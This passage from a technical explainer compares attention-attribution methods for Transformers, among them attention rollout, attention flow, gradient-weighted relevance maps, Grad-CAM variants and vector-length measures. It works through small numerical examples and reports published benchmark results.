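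Calculating rollout separately for each head is also problematic, because each head's output goes into the residual stream, and every head in the next layer receives it as part of its input. Following head 3 from layer to layer, for example, traces a route that the model doesn't keep separate. As a compromise, Abnar and Zuidema propose multiplying one head's attention map in the layer of interest by the averaged rollout of the layers below.

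Giving attention and the residual stream fixed, equal weights assumes that they contribute equally at every position, in every layer and for every input. The formula V + AV also leaves out the value vectors, the output projection and the feed-forward blocks, which can give a large attention weight little effect or a small one a large effect.

All entries of Â are 0 or more, so neither method can show that a token counts against the output. In the emoji example, "killer" may be keeping the probability of a positive verdict down to 0.59, but its flow would look the same if it supported that verdict. Contributions can also cancel. If a token reaches [CLS] by two paths with weights of 0.2, and the layers reverse the sign of its contribution on one of them, the net effect may be zero, but rollout would still add the two paths and give 0.4. Abnar and Zuidema suggest that later work could build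 the graph from Brunner and colleagues' effective attention, but this can be negative, and attention flow requires capacities of 0 or more.

Finally, the calculation does not depend on which output is being explained. If an image shows a cat and a dog, the rollout map for "cat" is identical to the map for "dog". Producing different maps for the two requires information about the outputs, which gradients can supply.

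### Why decoders favour the first token

Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without a causal mask, and they warn that both methods favour early tokens in a decoder. The bias appears even if every token divides its attention evenly among the positions it can see. With three tokens, the rows of A are then (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Adding the identity and halving gives (1, 0, 0), (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.17, 0.17, 0.67). After two such layers, the rollout scores for the last position are

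- first token: 0.17 × 1 + 0.17 × 0.25 + 0.67 × 0.17 = 0.32
- second token: 0.17 × 0.75 + 0.67 × 0.17 = 0.24
- third token: 0.67 × 0.67 = 0.44

The sums use unrounded weights. The third token scores highest because of the residual connection. The first token scores higher than the second, even though the last position attends to both equally, because the second position also passes on information from the first. With 12 layers instead of two, the scores become 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01, so a heatmap would show almost nothing except the first token.

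*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives an exact formula for this case that holds for any number of tokens and layers and any fixed residual share.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* explains that uniform attention is a realistic starting point because the queries and keys of an untrained model are unrelated, so the softmax gives all visible tokens similar weights. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows more generally that causal masking shifts attention towards earlier positions over successive layers. Position encodings that favour nearby tokens only partly offset this shift.

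Attention sinks make the problem worse. If every later position gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token, rollout moves 0.45 of the other tokens' remaining score to that token in each layer. After 12 layers, the first token has more than 99.9% of the score, even though a sink passes on little information.

Abnar and Zuidema recommend normalising for the range of positions each token can attend to. Metzger and colleagues do this for flow by dividing each score by a number that depends on the token's position, chosen so that all tokens would score the same if all attention weights were equal. They still found that the first token had the highest flow in GPT-2 and in DialoGPT, a conversational model, whatever the input. They suggest that DialoGPT may have learned this from very short Reddit posts. Attention sinks, which researchers described a year later, are a simpler explanation that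 also covers GPT-2.

Metzger and colleagues also extended flow to models with both an encoder and a decoder, by connecting the encoder's final positions to every layer of the decoder. They tested it on a model that finds variable values that make a logical formula true. In "b or (a and not a)", the part in brackets is always false, so only b matters. Flow from b was much higher than from a, even when they swapped the two parts of the formula. Few tests of these methods have such a clear right answer, but this one covers only two formulas.

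Some of the bias towards early tokens is real. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, used gradients to measure how much each position influences the next word in ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. The first and last positions often had more influence than the middle. A correction that made all positions equal would therefore remove a real property of the model along with the distortion.

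They then checked whether rollout predicts this pattern, using a distance that is 0 for identical patterns and 1 if all the influence would have to move from one end of the text to the other. On texts of 256 tokens, the average distance was 0.62 for rollout without the residual connection and 0.60 with the residual connection given its usual share of one half. When they replaced the half with a share measured separately in each layer, the distance fell to 0.09. Results were similar when they used blank-out instead of gradients. In some models, the fixed half worked better on longer texts. For one version of BLOOM at 2,048 tokens, the distance was 0.15 with the fixed half and 0.14 with the measured share.

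These figures measure average influence by position, because Herasimchyk and colleagues removed or averaged out the effect of the words themselves. They don't show that a measured share would pick out the right word in a particular sentence, but they show that the fixed half can badly distort the overall pattern in a deep decoder. Herasimchyk and colleagues also prove, under some technical conditions, that any fixed share of attention above zero eventually moves the whole score to the first token as the number of layers grows, although a smaller share takes more layers to do so.

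### Are attention flows Shapley values?

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. A player's Shapley value is the average amount that player adds to the payoff on joining, taken over every possible order in which the players could join. Suppose two players would each earn 10 alone but only 12 together. Each adds 10 when joining first and 2 when joining second, so each has a Shapley value of 6. The values sum to the full payoff, players who add the same amount to every group get the same value, and a player who never adds anything gets 0.

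Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argue that attention flow has these properties, while raw attention and rollout don't. They define a game in which the players are tokens from the same layer and a group's payoff is the total flow through it. They calculate a maximum flow once, with all tokens present, and don't recalculate it when they block tokens. Blocking a token therefore removes exactly the flow through that token, whichever others are present, so its Shapley value equals its flow.

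Metzger and colleagues object that tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity elsewhere in the network. The tokens a and b do so in the two-layer example, because both depend on the pipe of 0.4 from [CLS] to position a. Alone, each can have a flow of 0.4, but together they still have only 0.4. The Shapley values therefore depend on how one defines the payoff:

| Payoff of a group of tokens | Value of a | Value of b |
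|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow, recalculated for each group | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Flow through the group in one maximum flow for all tokens | any amount from 0 to 0.4 | the rest of the 0.4 |
| Sum of the separate maximum flows of its tokens | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The middle row is Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's game. Its weakness is that the maximum flow isn't unique. The algorithm may send 0.4 to a and nothing to b, or the reverse, even though the two tokens add the same amount to every group when one recalculates the flow. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht saw this in practice when they built the graph in two equivalent ways and got different scores for every sentence they tried.

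Abnar and Zuidema's method, which uses a separate calculation for each token, matches the last row. Metzger and colleagues prove that these flows are Shapley values if a group's payoff is defined as the sum of its members' flows, a result they call trivial. The same definition would turn any list of scores into Shapley values, including rollout's. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's argument against rollout doesn't rule this out, because they assume a different payoff, based on the attention the players give.

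In all three games the payoff is an amount of flow, not the model's prediction. Sarpong and Commey stress that the payoff is often the most important choice in an explanation based on Shapley values. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky accept that total flow doesn't measure whether a prediction is correct, though they think it reflects the model's confidence. A value of zero means only that a token adds nothing to the flow, which leaves out much of what the model computes. It therefore doesn't establish their further suggestion that if a token's flow drops to zero in some layer, the model must already have extracted all the token's information about the answer.

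### Newer versions of the algorithms

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht make the maximum flow unique by adding a penalty that rises without limit as a pipe gets close to empty or full. In the two-layer example, this rules out giving the whole 0.4 to either token. They prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values. However, the payoff is again a sum of flows fixed in advance, so Metzger and colleagues' point about triviality still applies.

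They also try different capacities: plain attention weights, the gradients of the chosen output with respect to these weights, and the product of the two. They set negative values to 0 and average over heads. To compare methods, they mask between 10% and 90% of the tokens, starting with the highest scores, and average the drop in the probability of the predicted class, where a larger drop is better.

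| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Flow, plain attention | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Flow, attention × gradient | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |

The version with attention and gradients beats plain flow on all five collections of reviews and news articles. Both versions use the penalty that makes the flow unique, so the gain comes from the gradients. Rollout does worse than raw attention on four of the five collections, so its success on verb number doesn't carry over to these classifiers. The new version is slow to calculate, like plain flow, and its software works only with encoders.

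*Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) instead stays within one head. It treats the head's attention map as a set of probabilities for moving from token to token and repeats the moves until the distribution over tokens settles. It calls the result TokenRank, after PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by their links. A token scores highly if it gets attention from tokens that themselves get a lot. If token 1 gives 0.5 of its attention to itself and 0.5 to token 2, while token 2 gives 0.25 to token 1 and 0.75 to itself, the distribution settles at ⅓ for token 1 and ⅔ for token 2.

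TokenRank measures how central a token is within a head. It doesn't trace information through the model, because the model applies each head's map only once before the next layer. The distribution may also depend on the starting point, as the paper acknowledges. In layer 1 of the two-layer example, [CLS] and b attend only to themselves, so a process that starts at [CLS] stays there, while one that starts at a ends at b. In a decoder, repeated moves always end at the first token, because it can attend only to itself and every other token gives it at least a little attention.

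## How do gradients produce a relevance map for one output?

Unlike rollout and flow, a gradient-weighted relevance map starts from one chosen output, such as an image classifier's score for "cat", and keeps the attention that supports that output.

### What a gradient adds to an attention weight

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and a final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the gradient of the "cat" logit with respect to an attention weight is positive, slightly increasing that weight would raise the "cat" score, and if the gradient is negative, the same increase would lower it. Standard software computes the gradients for all attention weights in a single backward pass through the network.

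In the earlier "barked" example, the head's output had two entries. Suppose a logit rises by 1 for each unit of the first entry and falls by 0.5 for each unit of the second. More weight on a token adds more of its value vector to the output, so the gradients follow from the value vectors:

| Token | Attention weight | Value vector | Gradient | Attention × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.09 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.09 |
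| dog | 0.67 | (0, 2) | −1 | −0.67 |
| barked | 0.24 | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.12 |

The head attends most to "dog", but "dog" lowers this logit, which an attention map alone could not show. The gradient also partly solves the problem of attention sinks. A sink with a tiny value vector has a gradient close to 0, so the product of its attention and gradient is small even if it receives 0.9 of the attention.

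The weights in a row must sum to 1, so one can't increase unless others decrease, but the gradient is computed as if each weight could change alone. If all three tokens had a gradient of 2, moving attention from one to another wouldn't change the output, yet all three products of weight and gradient would be positive.

### Passing relevance back through the network

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) combines these gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes an output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, and divides it among the inputs. The chosen class starts with a relevance of 1 and all other classes with 0.

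In an ordinary layer, each number is a sum of contributions from the layer below. Suppose a number has a relevance of 1 and its contributions are 3, 1 and −2. Chefer and colleagues' method ignores the negative contribution and divides the relevance in proportion to the others, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. The usual LRP rule assumes that activations are never negative, but Transformers typically use activation functions such as GELU, which can return negative numbers, so the method has to be restricted to positive contributions.

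Two operations need special treatment because they combine two quantities that the network has computed, where an ordinary layer combines one such quantity with learned weights:

- A residual connection adds two vectors. If the entries are 100 and −99, their sum is 1, and proportional shares of a relevance of 1 are 100 and −99. The total is still 1, but such large numbers make the calculation unstable.
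- Attention multiplies the attention map by the value vectors. The LRP rule passes the full relevance to both factors, so a relevance of 1 becomes 2, as Chefer and colleagues prove in an appendix.

The method fixes both problems by normalising. If the two parts have total relevances S₁ and S₂, the first part gets the share |S₁| / (|S₁| + |S₂|) of the incoming relevance and the second part gets the rest. The residual connection in the example then passes on 0.503 and 0.497, and the matrix product passes on 0.5 and 0.5, so the total stays at 1 through every layer. However, the −99 has become +0.497, so a branch that reduced the sum now counts as a positive contribution.

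This backward pass produces a relevance matrix R for every head, with the same shape as the head's attention map. Chefer and colleagues multiply R by the gradient ∇A entry by entry (written ⊙), set negative results to 0 (written ⁺), average over the heads and add the identity matrix for the residual connection. They then multiply the layers:

Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

C = Ā_L × … × Ā₂ × Ā₁

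As in rollout, the top layer goes on the left of the matrix product. The paper numbers the layers from the output down, so its formula starts with Ā₁. Anyone who copies it into code that numbers layers from the input will multiply the matrices in the wrong order.

For a classifier, only the [CLS] row of C matters. Removing the entries for special tokens leaves one score per patch, and these scores are arranged in the same layout as the patches in the image. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives a 14 × 14 grid of scores. Interpolation enlarges the grid to the size of the image, so the smooth outlines in published heatmaps come from only 196 scores.

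*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of visual explanation methods, calls this approach more principled than rollout but "more architecture-aware". In practice, someone has to write a backward rule for every type of layer in the model.

### A rule without LRP

Later in 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf published a simpler rule in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. It uses the attention map itself where the earlier method used LRP relevance:

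Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

R ← R + ĀR

R starts as the identity matrix, and each layer, from the lowest to the highest, updates it to R + ĀR. Since R + ĀR = (I + Ā)R, this is rollout with gradient-weighted attention and without the division by 2. *SkipPLUS* (2024) points out that rollout can combine any token-to-token scores, not only attention weights. Code for the gradient-weighted method needs only the attention maps and their gradients, whereas LRP needs its own version of every layer.

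The rule sets negative products to zero in each head before averaging across heads. If two heads have products of 0.4 and −0.4 for the same link, the link gets 0.2, whereas averaging first would give 0.

The two-layer network from the section on rollout shows how the rule works. Suppose that for the chosen output, only three links have gradients other than 0:

| Link | Attention weight | Gradient | Product | After removing negatives |
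|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, a to a | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Layer 1, a to b | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Layer 2, [CLS] to a | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

After layer 1, the row of R for position a is (0, 1, 0.4), with the tokens in the order [CLS], a, b. The row for [CLS] is still (1, 0, 0). Layer 2 adds 0.8 times the row for position a:

(1, 0, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1, 0.4) = (1, 0.8, 0.32)

Token a therefore scores 0.8 and token b scores 0.32, compared with 0.24 and 0.16 under plain rollout. The new scores don't add up to a fixed total, so only their relative sizes are meaningful.

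Token a's entire relevance of 0.8 comes from the identity matrix, which has no gradient. The rule is based on the assumption that position a still holds its own token in full and that this content raises the output. But the gradient of −0.5 means that what a passes to itself through attention lowers the output. The residual stream may carry more useful information about a, but the rule doesn't include a test for this.

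The relative sizes of the scores also depend on the scale of the gradients. Dividing every logit by 100 wouldn't change which class the model predicts, but it would make all the gradients 100 times smaller. Then a would score 0.008 and b would score 0.008 × 0.004 = 0.000032, so b's score would fall from 40% of a's to 0.4%. Chefer and colleagues observe that multiplying by gradients typically makes the entries small. Information that reaches [CLS] through another position can therefore almost vanish from the map.

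### Models that read text and images together

The simpler rule also works when one set of tokens attends to another. LXMERT, a model that answers questions about pictures, processes text and image in separate streams, and each stream attends to the other at certain layers. For such models, Chefer and colleagues keep four relevance matrices, for text to text, image to image, text to image and image to text. The first two start as identity matrices, and the other two start as zeros because no information has passed between the streams yet.

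When the text attends to the image, Ā has a row for each text token and a column for each image token. The updates, with t for text and i for image, are

R_ti ← R_ti + (R̄_tt)ᵀ Ā R̄_ii

R_tt ← R_tt + Ā R_it

The superscript ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The first update gives relevance to the image tokens that the text attends to, and to any other image tokens whose information was already mixed into them. The second is needed because the image positions may already contain information from the text, and attention now carries that information back to the text stream. Later self-attention in the text mixes the image information held at the text positions, so it updates R_ti as well as R_tt.

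The bars stand for a normalisation that compensates for the small gradients. It subtracts the identity, scales each row of the remainder to sum to 1, and adds the identity back. Suppose the position of patch 1 has a relevance of 1 for itself and 0.02 for patch 2. After normalisation, both values are 1. If a text token then has a gradient-weighted attention of 0.3 to patch 1, and the text tokens haven't yet mixed with one another, both patches gain 0.3. Without normalisation, they would gain 0.3 and 0.006. Normalisation therefore gives a position's own content the same weight as everything it has gathered from elsewhere, which is the same fixed half-and-half split that rollout uses.

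In an encoder-decoder, information passes only from the encoder to the decoder, so three matrices are enough. Chefer and colleagues use DETR, a model that finds objects in photographs. Each decoder position stands for one possible object, and its row shows which parts of the picture contributed to the detection. A photograph of two cats can therefore have a separate map for each cat.

*Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) adapts the approach to models that generate text about an image one token at a time. Each generated token gets its own map of the text and image tokens before it. The paper describes the highlighted links as both "used", because the attention is large, and "useful for the current prediction", because the gradient is large and positive. The method starts from the cross-entropy at selected output tokens, an error that falls as a token becomes more likely. The gradients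 of an error have the opposite sign to those of a score, so a programmer has to reverse their sign before removing negative values. Otherwise the map shows the links that made the token less likely.

### Perturbation tests and the results of 2021

A perturbation test removes parts of the input in order of their relevance scores and measures how the model's accuracy changes. Positive perturbation removes the highest-scoring parts first, so accuracy should fall quickly if the map correctly identifies the parts the model relies on. Negative perturbation removes the lowest-scoring parts first, and accuracy should stay high for as long as possible.

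Chefer and colleagues ran both tests with ViT-Base on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They masked 10% to 90% of the pixels and calculated the area under the curve (AUC) of accuracy against the share masked. A better map gives a lower AUC for positive perturbation and a higher AUC for negative perturbation. They made the maps for either the predicted class or the true class.

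| Method | Positive, predicted class | Positive, true class | Negative, predicted class | Negative, true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, top layer | 23.99 | – | 45.55 | – |
| Rollout | 20.05 | – | 53.10 | – |
| Grad-CAM on attention | 34.06 | 33.56 | 41.52 | 42.02 |
| LRP relevance of the top attention map | 19.64 | 19.64 | 50.49 | 50.49 |
| LRP with gradients, all layers | 17.03 | 16.04 | 54.16 | 55.04 |
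| Attention with gradients (simpler rule) | 17.32 | 16.72 | 54.61 | 55.67 |

Both of Chefer and colleagues' methods beat rollout, by about 3 points on positive perturbation and 1 to 1.5 points on negative. Their LRP-based method has a positive AUC of 17.03, where lower is better. Replacing its gradient with the attention weight raises the AUC to 18.23, while keeping the gradient and removing LRP raises it only to 17.32. LRP therefore adds little when gradients are used, and Chefer and colleagues conclude that one can leave it out.

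Combining the layers also helped less than one might expect. With LRP and gradients, the top layer alone scored 18.01, which beat rollout through all the layers.

The columns for the true class show whether a map changes with the class. Chefer and colleagues' two methods score better when they explain the true class. LRP relevance alone scores exactly the same, and they report that its maps look nearly identical for different classes. Rollout produces the same map for every class, but it still scores close to their methods on negative perturbation, probably because most ImageNet photographs show one main object and any map that finds it does well.

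They ran similar tests on 10,000 questions about pictures. Removing question words in order of relevance gave LXMERT an AUC of 21.61 with the simpler rule, 21.68 with the LRP-based method and 39.29 with rollout. For image tokens, the figures were 51.10, 52.75 and 57.23. Accuracy never reached 0, even when they removed one of the two inputs completely, because the models could often guess the answer from the other.

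Other tests compared the maps with human annotations. On 4,276 photographs with outlined objects, the LRP-based method reached an average overlap of 61.95% with the object, against 55.42% for rollout. On film reviews, it agreed best with the passages people had marked as reasons for the verdict. Chefer and colleagues criticise Abnar and Zuidema for testing rollout only against scores computed from the network itself. Jacovi and Goldberg, by contrast, argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. If a model recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water and gets a poor score for overlap. Perturbation tests come closer to measuring faithfulness than comparisons with annotations, which measure plausibility.

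The largest gap appeared when Chefer and colleagues turned DETR's relevance maps into outlines of objects in 5,000 photographs. DETR had learned only to draw boxes around objects, so the outlines had to come from the maps. Average precision, which has a maximum of 100, is high when a large share of a method's outlines match real objects, even when less certain detections are included. It was 0.1 for rollout, 5.6 for raw attention, 7.2 for the LRP-based method and 13.1 for the simpler rule. DETR's own boxes scored 51.8.

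These figures depend on a lenient standard for overlap, which is the area an outline and an object share divided by the area they cover together. Chefer and colleagues lowered the minimum overlap from 0.5 to 0.2, so an outline as large as the object needs to share only a third of its area with it, instead of two thirds. They also left out small objects. They report that with a stricter standard, their method did two to three times better than chance and the others only slightly better. The LRP-based method was also at a disadvantage. It has no rule for attention between decoder and encoder, so they had to use only the last such map. The difference between 7.2 and 13.1 is therefore evidence for the new update rules, but little evidence about LRP.

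### The loss of negative evidence

Setting negative products to 0 discards evidence against the output. Suppose the two-layer network has a second output that competes with the first, and whose gradients all have the opposite sign. The gradient for the link from [CLS] to a in layer 2 is then −1, so the product is −0.8, which the rule sets to 0. Nothing else connects [CLS] to a or b, so both tokens score 0. The map would look the same if the tokens were irrelevant, even though both links that supported the first output count against this one. In the "barked" example, the rule would also erase "dog", which had the strongest effect of the three tokens.

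Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, ask why nearly everyone keeps only the positive part. They try two alternatives, taking the gradients' absolute values and keeping their signs. Absolute values give maps that show the objects in a picture but are the same for every class. Signed gradients work well for pictures of two different animals, giving positive scores to the chosen animal and negative scores to the other, but they give poor maps for pictures of a single animal. Cui and colleagues suggest that the other 999 classes then all depend on the same region and change the map in ways that are hard to interpret.

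Multiplying signed products across layers also causes an error. In the small network, the [CLS] row is (1, 0.72, 0.32) for the first output and (1, −0.88, 0.32) for the competing output. Token b gets +0.32 in both rows, even though attention to b raises one output and lowers the other. The layer 1 gradient already measures the effect on the final output, including the effect of layer 2. Multiplying it by the negative product in layer 2 applies the sign a second time, and the two minus signs cancel.

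In their own perturbation test, Cui and colleagues joined each of 5,000 ImageNet pictures to a picture of a zebra. The signed rule and Chefer and colleagues' rule performed very similarly on positive perturbation, but the signed rule did clearly better on negative perturbation. It removed the zebra first, so the model recognised the original object more often. The test suits a signed map because every picture contains a strong competing object. Cui and colleagues describe perturbation tests as a crude indicator.

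Another way to keep negative evidence is to explain the difference between two logits instead of one. Cui and colleagues applied this to a photograph labelled "kite" that ViT classified as a bald eagle. The map showed that the model treated the bird's white head, the most typical feature of a bald eagle, as evidence for "kite". They then found many bald eagles among the training photographs labelled "kite". These wrong labels would explain the map well, and retraining on corrected labels could confirm this.

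*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) combines gradient-weighted rollout with a comparison between the chosen class and all the others, weighted by their probabilities, and reports more detailed maps for some pictures. The comparison made little difference in a picture of sushi and ramen, where one class dominated and many others had probabilities of about 0.05. A simpler option, used in a Hugging Face demonstration, is to run Chefer and colleagues' rule separately for positive and negative sentiment and show both maps.

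### Grad-CAM, gradient rollout and newer variants

Grad-CAM is an older method from convolutional networks, which process images as stacks of grids called feature maps. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) describes its use on a ViT. The method arranges the patch vectors in the shape of the picture, so that the values at each vector position form a grid. For each grid, it averages the gradient of the chosen class's score over all patches and multiplies the grid by this average. It then adds up the weighted grids.

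Grad-CAM can't work at the end of a ViT, because the classifier reads only the [CLS] vector and the gradients for the patches are all 0. Chefer and colleagues therefore applied it to the top attention layer, using the [CLS] row of each head as a grid. Grad-CAM averages each head's gradients, which can cancel out the head's contribution. Suppose a head gives two patches weights of 0.6 and 0.2, with gradients of 1 and −1. The average gradient is 0, so Grad-CAM gives both patches 0 from this head. Multiplying each weight by its own gradient, as in Chefer and colleagues' rule, gives 0.6 and −0.2. HiResCAM, a version of Grad-CAM, also multiplies entry by entry, as *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) explains.

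The name "gradient rollout" covers several different calculations. In the reproducibility review, it means averaging attention times gradient over the heads and multiplying the results across layers. *Protego* (2025), a paper on detecting manipulated images, uses the name for a version of Chefer and colleagues' LRP-based formula. Orobix's *vit explainability* library adds a setting that discards a share of the entries (0.9 by default), and it reads only four layers by default to reduce the load on the graphics processor. Two gradient rollout maps may therefore differ because of the software used. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (Barekatain and Glocker, 2025) compared gradient rollout with Grad-CAM and found that Grad-CAM's maps were more precise and gradient rollout's were more scattered.

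Recent variants use the gradient in different places:

- GMAR uses it to weight whole heads. Jo, Jang and Park (2025), in *GMAR*, add up the absolute gradients in each head, divide by the total for all heads, and use the resulting weights in rollout. A head that strongly opposes the chosen class gets as much weight as one that strongly supports it.
- *LeGrad* (2025) uses the gradient itself as the score, without multiplying it by the attention weight, and combines the results of all layers. A link with little attention can therefore still score highly.
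- Decision-Aware Attention Propagation (DAP) steers rollout with Grad-CAM. Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, rescale the Grad-CAM scores to run from 0 to 1, multiply the attention to each patch by its score in every layer, and make the rows sum to 1 again. The patch with the lowest Grad-CAM score drops out of every path.

Jo and colleagues compared these methods on 800 ImageNet photographs. The table shows their results for ViT-Base, including those for AGCAM, another method that combines attention and gradients. Deletion is positive perturbation measured by the model's confidence instead of its accuracy, so lower is better. Insertion adds the highest-scoring regions first and measures how the confidence rises, so higher is better. Class sensitivity compares the map for the predicted class with the map for the runner-up,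 and is 0 if both rank the patches identically.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Class sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.397 | 0.654 | 0.000 |
| GMAR | 0.396 | 0.653 | 0.000 |
| Chefer and colleagues, LRP-based | 0.309 | 0.703 | 0.027 |
| LeGrad | 0.242 | 0.754 | 0.146 |
| AGCAM | 0.235 | 0.759 | 0.110 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.248 | 0.748 | 0.262 |
| DAP | 0.249 | 0.755 | 0.259 |

GMAR is almost indistinguishable from plain rollout here. The paper that introduced it used a smaller set of low-resolution photographs, on which GMAR improved the deletion score from 12.17 to 10.62, while Grad-CAM reached 10.09. The later result is less surprising given that GMAR only changes how much each head counts and ignores the signs of the gradients.

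Chefer and colleagues' method also has a very low class sensitivity, 0.027, for a method designed to be class-specific. Jo and colleagues print the formula for this score as 1 − ρ/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the maps for the two classes, but identical maps would then score 0.5. The zeros they report fit (1 − ρ)/2 instead, which would make 0.027 a correlation of about 0.95. The runner-up is often a similar class, such as another breed of dog, so some agreement is reasonable. But the maps from LeGrad and Grad-CAM differed much more for the same pairs of classes.

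DAP's class sensitivity seems to come from Grad-CAM. When Jo and colleagues ran plain rollout and multiplied only the finished map by the Grad-CAM scores, class sensitivity was 0.252, compared with 0.259 for the full method. With only the most important tenth of the patches shown, the model kept 62.9% of its confidence, compared with 63.3% for the full method. By these measures, steering every layer, as the full method does, adds very little.

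The ranking also changes with the model. On ViT-Large, the LRP-based method had a deletion score of 0.609, worse than rollout's 0.564. Grad-CAM did much better in this comparison than in Chefer and colleagues' tests, where it ranked last in the table. The two teams used different photographs and measures, and may not have applied Grad-CAM to the same part of the model.

*Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers* (Sula, 2026) extends the simpler rule by applying its idea of combining activity with gradients to features from sparse autoencoders. These networks re-express a model's activations as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Depending on the dataset, the method improved one measure of faithfulness by 9.7% to 43.0% over the simpler rule, and results on a test that removes pixels by 1.8% to 10.8%.

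### When the gradient is zero

All these methods rely on gradients, which measure only the effect of small changes to the input. If the output is saturated, a little more or less of an input makes no difference, so even a decisive input can have a gradient of 0.

Suppose a film review contains "awful" and "boring", and a head at [CLS] gives each a weight of 0.4. Each has a value of 4 and all other words have 0, so the head's output is 0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.2. A later layer caps this number at 1, which is enough for a negative verdict. Changing either weight slightly leaves the sum above 1, so both gradients are 0, and both words get a relevance of 0 from this head. Setting one weight to 0 doesn't change the verdict either, because the other word still contributes 1.6, and the verdict changes only if both words are removed.

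The final softmax causes a milder form of saturation. In a model with two classes, the gradient of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the two logits. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999, so a map based on the probability would have much smaller gradients for a confident prediction. In the simpler rule, this also shrinks the scores of indirect paths relative to direct ones. Computing the map from the logit avoids this problem, but it doesn't prevent saturation inside the network, as in the review.

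Integrated gradients, a method that predates these maps, averages the gradient along a path from a neutral starting point (the baseline) to the actual input. In the example, the path can raise both weights together from 0 to 0.4. Each gradient is 4 until the sum reaches 1, which happens 31.25% of the way along the path, and 0 after that. The average gradient is therefore 1.25, and multiplying it by the weight of 0.4 gives each word a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to the full output of 1.

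Integrated gradients requires many backward passes instead of one, and its scores depend on the baseline. The Hugging Face demonstration offers two baselines for text, a token for unknown words and a padding token that fills empty space. Chefer and colleagues observe that integrated gradients tends to produce similar maps for different classes, so fixing saturation doesn't by itself make a map class-specific.

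## What is lost when value vectors and the rest of the network are left out?

An attention head multiplies each token's value vector by the token's attention weight, so the token's contribution to the head's output also depends on the length of its value vector. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09. If another token has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5, it contributes a vector of length 0.5, which is more than five times as long. An attention map would still show a strong link to the first token and a faint one to the second.

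### Weighting attention by vector length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure the length of the weighted vector. They first apply the output projection to the value vector, because the projection can stretch or shrink it. The measure is ‖αf(x)‖, where α is the attention weight, f(x) is the projected vector, and the double bars stand for length. For a layer with several heads, they add the heads' vectors before taking the length.

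Within a head of BERT-Base, the standard deviation of the vector lengths is on average 22% of their mean. In the head where they vary most, the lengths range from 0.96 to 12.66, so two tokens with the same attention weight can contribute amounts that differ by a factor of 13.

This changed the interpretation of BERT's attention to separators. On the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used, Kobayashi and colleagues confirmed that [SEP], [CLS], full stops and commas get very large weights, but found that they generally contribute little. For [SEP], weight and vector length have a rank correlation of −0.69, so the heads that attend to it most tend to get the shortest vectors from it. For ordinary tokens the correlation is only −0.06. Clark and colleagues had inferred from gradients that attention to [SEP] has very little effect. The vector lengths support this more directly, because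 they measure what the heads receive.

BERT also discounts common words in this way. Rarer words tend to have longer projected vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but attention weight is almost unrelated to word frequency (0.06), so an attention map alone would not show this discounting.

Kobayashi and colleagues trained a Transformer to translate German into English and matched each English word with the German word that had either the highest attention weight or the longest weighted vector. They compared these matches with a reference alignment, and the table shows the error rates, in percent, for the best layer. Each decoder position reads one English word and predicts the next, so its row can be taken to describe either word.

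| Word that the row describes | Highest weight | Longest weighted vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word predicted | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| The word just read | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Using vector lengths reduces the error by about 5 or 6 percentage points. Assigning the rows to the word just read reduces it by 16 to 18 points, so labelling the rows with the wrong word caused much of the apparent noise in these maps. Two standard alignment programs, fast_align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%.

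### How much comes from the residual stream

Rollout treats attention and the residual stream as each supplying half of the new vector at a position. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) measured the actual shares in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*.

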